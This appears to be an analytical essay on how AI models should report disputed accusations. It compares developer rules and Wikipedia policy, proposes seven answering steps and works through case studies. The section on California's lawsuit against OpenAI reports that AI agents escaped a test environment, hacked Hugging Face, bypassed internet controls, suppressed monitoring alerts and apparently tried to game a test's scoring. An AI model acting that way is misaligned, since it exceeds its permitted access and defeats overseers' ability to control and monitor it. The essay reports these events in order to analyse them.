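Lawsuits can document how a false answer causes harm. Wolf River's complaint describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that Google was wrong. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that called him a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that organisers cancelled a concert after reading it. These are allegations, and Wolf River stands to gain from a high estimate of its losses. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million in one letter and its total damages at $110 million to $210 million three months later.

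The decisions also give developers different incentives. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that the Georgia result encourages companies to be open about their products' limits. But adding a warning takes little effort, and a company that can avoid liability that way has less reason to improve the answers. Goldman notes that if such warnings are always enough, lawsuits of this kind will fail. He also worries that OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard that courts would judge it by. The Munich decision gives developers a reason to compare each summary with the pages it cites, which is more useful to readers.

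Complaints may matter in both countries. Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly from December 2023 and that Google's lawyers received two letters before any of the 22 answers appeared. Adams accepted that these warnings could help Starbuck prove actual malice. In Munich, the publishers had complained in February 2026, and Google later showed a different Overview explaining that the publisher should not be confused with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This is a good correction because it identifies the source of the mistake.

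A developer could also block all answers about anyone who complains. This would protect an innocent publisher, but it would equally protect a guilty company with good lawyers. It would be better to check the disputed claim against its sources and keep the parts they support.

Court cases can't show how often AI models make false accusations. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI in about two years, but most victims never see what a chatbot tells other people about them, and many of those who do can't afford to sue. Some disputes also end without a public ruling on the facts. A judge sent Battle's case to private arbitration, and Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck in August 2025. Starbuck's suit against Google includes a figure of 2,843,917 users who supposedly received false statements about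 him. That figure isn't a reliable measurement, because it came from Google's own AI and Adams accepted it only as a possibility.

None of the four decisions concerned an accurate report of a real accusation along with the accused's reply. Companies in Veldar's position have a reason not to sue over such a report, because the developer's lawyers could demand the internal records showing who decided to wait.

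## Written rules compared, and an answer built step by step

Without court rulings on accurate reports of real accusations, AI answers about such accusations depend mostly on the rules developers write for their own models. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The US government set conditions in 2025 for the language models it buys. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked on the same problem for much longer, and their rules on accusations are the most detailed.

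| Rules | How much attention each view gets | Wording on false balance | Accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's section on objectivity, October 2025 | In proportion to acceptance and evidence | Warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's passage on even-handedness, January 2026 | Balanced information on political questions, and several perspectives where consensus is lacking | None | Lists defamation among possible legal risks |
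| US executive order, July 2025 | Not specified | None | Not mentioned |
| Wikipedia's neutrality policy | In proportion to prominence in reliable sources | Warns that "equal validity" can create a false balance | Covered mainly by the policy on living people |
| Wikipedia's policy on living people | Due weight | Editors should report denials while "avoiding false balance" | Detailed rules |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

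For factual questions, OpenAI wants its models to use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, models should generally give context without taking a stance, but they should plainly call slavery or genocide wrong. Models should describe the significant perspectives on a topic fairly and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

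That wording rules out an automatic even split. But how widely an accusation is accepted often doesn't match the evidence for it. Half a town may believe a rumour that has no evidence behind it, or hardly anyone may believe a whistleblower who has the documents. The section gives no rule for such cases.

OpenAI comes closest to naming false balance when it instructs models to answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". Its examples include whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war. Neither involves a disputed fact about anyone's conduct. To apply the instruction to Veldar, a model would first have to decide whether the company's denial is a valid opposing perspective, which is roughly what the user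 is asking.

OpenAI's honesty rule is more useful here. Unless someone with authority over the model explicitly instructs otherwise, the model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, which OpenAI calls "lying by omission". A model that had read the test report but relayed only what the engineer and Veldar each say would arguably break this rule, even if everything it said was true. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the company's models to "a high-integrity human assistant", and such an assistant would mention the test after reading the court file.

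OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. This is a fair reason for a model not to say how harshly the public should judge Veldar, but it doesn't affect whether the model should report that 9 of 200 heaters jammed.

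OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This change is relevant to questions that take an accusation for granted.

Anthropic wants Claude to "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions" and to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Taken literally, the second instruction would cover nearly all accusations, because there is seldom an expert consensus on them, even when the documents are strong. But in the same passage Anthropic also asks for accuracy and comprehensiveness on politically sensitive topics, and a model that applied that standard to Veldar would include the test report.

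Anthropic's preference for judgment over rules may explain why the passage contains so little about accusations. Anthropic thinks rules often don't fit unforeseen situations and lead to poor results when people follow them rigidly. But it also thinks clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. A false accusation against a private person seems to meet that test, since the victim may never learn of it and the user can't easily tell that it's false.

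Both companies let businesses that build products on their models change these defaults. Anthropic thinks Claude should generally accommodate these changes within the limits set elsewhere in the constitution. OpenAI tries to keep outside customisation from biasing ChatGPT itself, and it acknowledges that users may not know when a business has changed the default. Veldar's customer-service bot could therefore run on a model with good default rules and still describe the lawsuit from Veldar's point of view.

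### What the US government requires

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

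The White House budget office issued purchasing guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The principles apply to developers through contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government does not have to follow them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, it can charge the vendor for removing the model.

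The clause on uncertainty refers to reliable information, and a denial may not be reliable, so the clause would not justify calling every denied accusation uncertain. The neutrality principle could still make vendors cautious. A politician's allies can complain of partisanship if a model states that the evidence against the politician is strong, while fewer people are likely to complain if it calls a well-documented accusation "disputed".

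### Wikipedia on weight and on living people

Wikipedia's neutrality policy has a section titled "Giving 'equal validity' can create a false balance". Under this policy, editors represent significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Editors can agree on prominence more easily than on truth, but prominence can lag behind the evidence, as when fifty newspapers report an accusation and only two report that it proved unfounded.

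A stricter policy covers living people. Editors must immediately remove contentious claims that have no source or a poor one. An accusation against a public figure belongs in an article if it is noteworthy, relevant and well documented, but editors should leave it out if they can't find multiple reliable third-party sources. Editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that someone who is not a public figure committed a crime, unless a court has convicted that person. The policy does not normally cover companies, so Veldar would get less protection than a manager named in the article.

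Under the same policy, editors should also report a public figure's denial of an allegation, while respecting due weight and "avoiding false balance". Editors disagree about how to apply this when the denial is predictable. The essay *Mandy Rice-Davies applies* argues that such a denial often adds nothing worth including. Rice-Davies was a witness in a 1963 court case, and when a lawyer told her that Lord Astor denied having an affair with her, she replied that he would, wouldn't he. Other editors answer that fairness to living people requires including the denial in every case. The essay is only advice, so it can't override the policy.

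Both groups are partly right. A routine denial is weak evidence, so it deserves little space, but a reader who sees no denial may wrongly assume there was none. A short clause such as "which she denies" prevents that mistake as well as three sentences of quotation would.

### Seven steps

Even together, these rules don't specify how a model should write the answer about Veldar. The steps below go from the question to a finished answer. Some are based on experiments or court cases, and others mostly on judgment.

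1. Identify the kind of dispute. A reader's comment under *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* calls vague two-sided answers "not good enough for high stakes situations" and proposes that models separate empirical claims from value judgments. Experiments support treating the two differently. People on both sides approved of balanced answers about divisive values, while balanced reports on settled science misled readers. But no experiment has tested whether sorting questions this way improves answers about accusations, so this step rests partly on judgment.

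2. Find the accusation in a reliable source that the model can open. Chatbots have cited a real lawsuit and a real magazine for accusations that neither contained. These failures make this the best supported of the seven steps. Several websites that copied the same report count as one source. If the model finds no reliable source, it should tell the user so and stop there.

3. Decide whether to mention the accusation. If the user asked about it, the model should normally answer. If not, the decision depends on how relevant and well documented the charge is and on how much harm it could do. The experiments suggest that false accusations do more harm to unfamiliar people than to well-known politicians. That supports setting a higher bar for private people, but where to put the bar is a matter of judgment. Wikipedia's demand for multiple independent sources is a reasonable starting point. A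 lower bar makes sense for dangerous products, because someone asking which heater to buy needs to know about the lawsuit.

4. Split the accusation into parts. For each part, the model should work out whether the accused has admitted it, an independent body has found it to be true, the parties dispute it, or nobody has produced evidence for it. A company that settles a lawsuit without accepting liability has not admitted anything. Nobody has tested this way of dividing an answer on readers, so it rests on judgment. The nearest evidence is the Dutch research on inferences, which suggests that correcting one part won't automatically correct the others.

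5. State the weight of evidence explicitly, and put it first. The case for stating it is good, since neither a lopsided panel of experts nor a phrase such as "is controversial" reliably led people to the right conclusion. The case for putting it first is weaker. Order made no difference to perceived agreement in Koehler's experiment, and Rode and colleagues got results from two sentences near the end of an article. But chatbot users may not read that far. When the model can't judge the evidence, it should say so, because a wrong verdict can leave people worse off than no verdict.

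6. Give the rebuttal with its evidence, or make clear that it is a bare denial. Refutations mostly helped the innocent in the experiments, while bare denials also helped the guilty. Nobody appears to have tested whether pointing out the lack of evidence changes what readers think of a denial, so the wording is a matter of judgment. "Veldar denies this but has not published any evidence" is better than calling the denial "bare", which can sound like a second accusation. If the model found no reply, it should not imply that the accused refused to give one.

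7. Date the answer. The model should give the date of its newest source and the stage any legal case had reached by then. This needs no experiment, since courts dismiss cases and companies admit faults after a model has learned about them.

A model can do all this work and still write a short answer. The weighed answer about Veldar at the beginning took four sentences.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

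On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether this happened and whether OpenAI was to blame.

The question combines a factual dispute about what the agents did, a partly technical one about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and a legal one about whether the company is a "public nuisance", as California claims. The accusation is in a court filing, the accused is a large company and the user asked about it directly, so there is no reason to leave it out.

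| Part of the case | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July | Admitted | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and report of 26 August |
| About 700 agents took part | Independently found | An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, as well as the complaint |
| The agents gained access to five customer datasets | Reported by the victim | Hugging Face's own investigation |
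| OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but publicly disclosed only 27 | Alleged | The state's account in the complaint |
| The attack was foreseeable | Alleged, with some public support | Earlier incidents |
| OpenAI knowingly left out necessary safeguards and misled the public | Alleged | No court finding |

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and admitted that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company also acknowledged in its August report that the models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

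The claim about 80 incidents is harder to classify. The state says OpenAI admitted it to investigators, but the public knows of the admission only from the state. Until OpenAI confirms it or the state produces the record, a model should attribute the claim to the complaint. Writing "OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times" would present one side's account as fact.

Two statements about the damage also appear to conflict. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents gained access to five customer datasets. Most likely, each company meant its own customers. An answer that quoted only OpenAI would give a false impression of what happened, and one that quoted both without explanation would suggest that one of them was lying.

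The agents' motive is less certain than the attack itself. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

California's claims about blame need different kinds of evidence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which it could support by showing what a careful developer would have expected. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". To prove that, the state would need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew, probably from internal records.

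The complaint cites an early October report in which OpenAI disclosed that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after the July attack, so they don't by themselves show what the company could have foreseen. The dates of earlier incidents are better evidence. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Those dates give some support to the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but it also matters when its staff learned of the incidents.

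Boone quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. In the quoted reply, OpenAI neither denies the attack nor refutes the state's claims. The measures it took afterward don't show that its earlier precautions were adequate. And if every major lab had already identified the problem before July, the attack would have been easier to foresee.

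A weighed answer to the user might read:

> OpenAI has acknowledged that AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI was to blame. California alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI knowingly went without adequate safeguards and misled the public. There is some public evidence that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before July, but less about what the company knew at the time. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since improved its safeguards. This answer relies on news reports up to 17 November 2026, not on the complaint itself.

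A side-by-side answer might say only that California accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and that OpenAI considers the lawsuit unfair. A reader could easily conclude that the attack was in doubt, although OpenAI announced it. The same format works better for the claim that the company misled the public. News reports contain little independent evidence of this, so a weighed answer can add only that no court has ruled and that OpenAI didn't address the figure of 80 in its published reply.

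### When a model answers about its own maker

ChatGPT has a conflict of interest when a user asks it about this lawsuit, because OpenAI made it. Finke and Casper found that some models, including OpenAI's, favour their own makers. A rival's model has a conflict too, because the rival may gain if OpenAI looks bad, and because Pusateri's claim about "every major AI lab" also concerns the rival's safety record.

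In one example from OpenAI's rules, a user asks for a critique of the company for not releasing all its models openly. The model should write the critique, and refusing to criticise its maker breaks the rules. This safeguard is useful, but the example concerns a business policy that OpenAI announced itself. An allegation that the company deceived the public is a harder test, because a frank answer could embarrass the company during a lawsuit.

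A model can disclose the conflict in one sentence, such as "OpenAI, which is the defendant, made this model", and link to the complaint so that users can check its account. People might discount an accurate account of the lawsuit once they know who made the model, much as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. Disclosure still seems right because users have good reason to want that information, but this is a judgment about honesty that the experiments can't settle.

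Developers can also check for bias by giving a model the same documents twice, once with the developer's real name and once with an invented company's, and comparing the answers. If the model calls the evidence "strong" against the invented company and "contested" against its maker, the developer has found a bias to fix. The test works best with obscure or invented events, since a model would recognise the Hugging Face attack whatever name the documents used.

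### A rumour about a private person

Suppose anonymous posts claim that Mara Ostrin, an invented schoolteacher, stole money from a fund for school trips. No newspaper has reported the claim, and neither the school nor the police have commented. A parent asks a chatbot, "Who teaches at the school?"

The model should list Ostrin as a teacher and leave out the rumour. It has no reliable source for the claim, and the parent didn't ask about it.

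If the parent asks whether Ostrin stole the money, the model could reply that it found only anonymous posts and no evidence for the claim. It should add that this doesn't establish whether the claim is true. A refusal such as "I can't discuss allegations about Mara Ostrin" would be worse than it looks, because it reveals that allegations exist and suggests that they are too serious to discuss.

OpenAI's privacy rule might still make a model more likely to refuse. It bars models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is available online, and what counts as sensitive depends partly on context. Telling a parent who already knows the rumour that there is no evidence for it reveals nothing private, but listing details from the posts might reveal private information.

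A side-by-side answer would harm Ostrin: "Some people accuse Ostrin of stealing from a school trip fund. She has not commented." It presents a few anonymous posts as "some people" and makes her silence look suspicious, although perhaps nobody has asked her for a comment and she may not know about the posts.

The format would serve the parent better if the local newspaper had reported that the school's treasurer accused Ostrin, that she says the money went on a hotel deposit, and that auditors have not finished. The model could then report both accounts, with the date and the pending audit, because it would have no basis for preferring either. Ostrin's explanation would also be specific enough for the auditors to check against the hotel's records.

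### A false accusation against an ethnic group

As plague spread across Europe in 1348 and 1349, people accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and mobs and local authorities killed thousands of them. If a user asked a chatbot whether Jews poisoned the wells, a side-by-side answer would say that many people at the time accused them and that Jewish communities denied it. Both statements are true, but the answer makes a refuted charge look like an open question.

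The answer should begin with "No". A bacterium causes plague, and poisoned wells do not spread it. Pope Clement VI did not know about bacteria, but he pointed out in 1348 that the disease was also killing Jews and was striking places where no Jews lived. These facts refute the accusation, so including a denial would add nothing.

The case also shows why a model needs to examine how an admission was obtained. In 1348, officials in Savoy tortured Jews into confessing. A model that sorted the evidence mechanically might find the word "confessed" in a chronicle and class the charge as admitted.

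Presenting two sides is also a poor fit for accusations against a whole group, such as an ethnic group, because nobody can reply on behalf of every member the way Veldar can issue a statement or Ostrin can explain where the money went. Looking for "the group's response" accepts the accuser's assumption that its members act together and must answer for one another.

The same problem arises with new rumours that nobody has had time to refute. If posts claim that immigrants from a certain country have poisoned a town's water, the model may find no test results yet. It should report that it found no evidence of poisoning and pass on any official safety advice. If the police later charge one person, the model can report the charge, the evidence and the person's reply. It should present the charge as an accusation against that person alone, because it isn't evidence against other people from the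 same country.

A model doesn't need to avoid such accusations altogether. OpenAI lets its models quote hateful claims for educational purposes if they provide proper context. In its example, an acceptable answer labels an antisemitic slogan as extremist propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people, while an unacceptable one only calls it a common slogan of the time. A student who asks why so many people believed the story about the wells may need to read what the accusers wrote, and the model can quote them after telling the student that the story was false.
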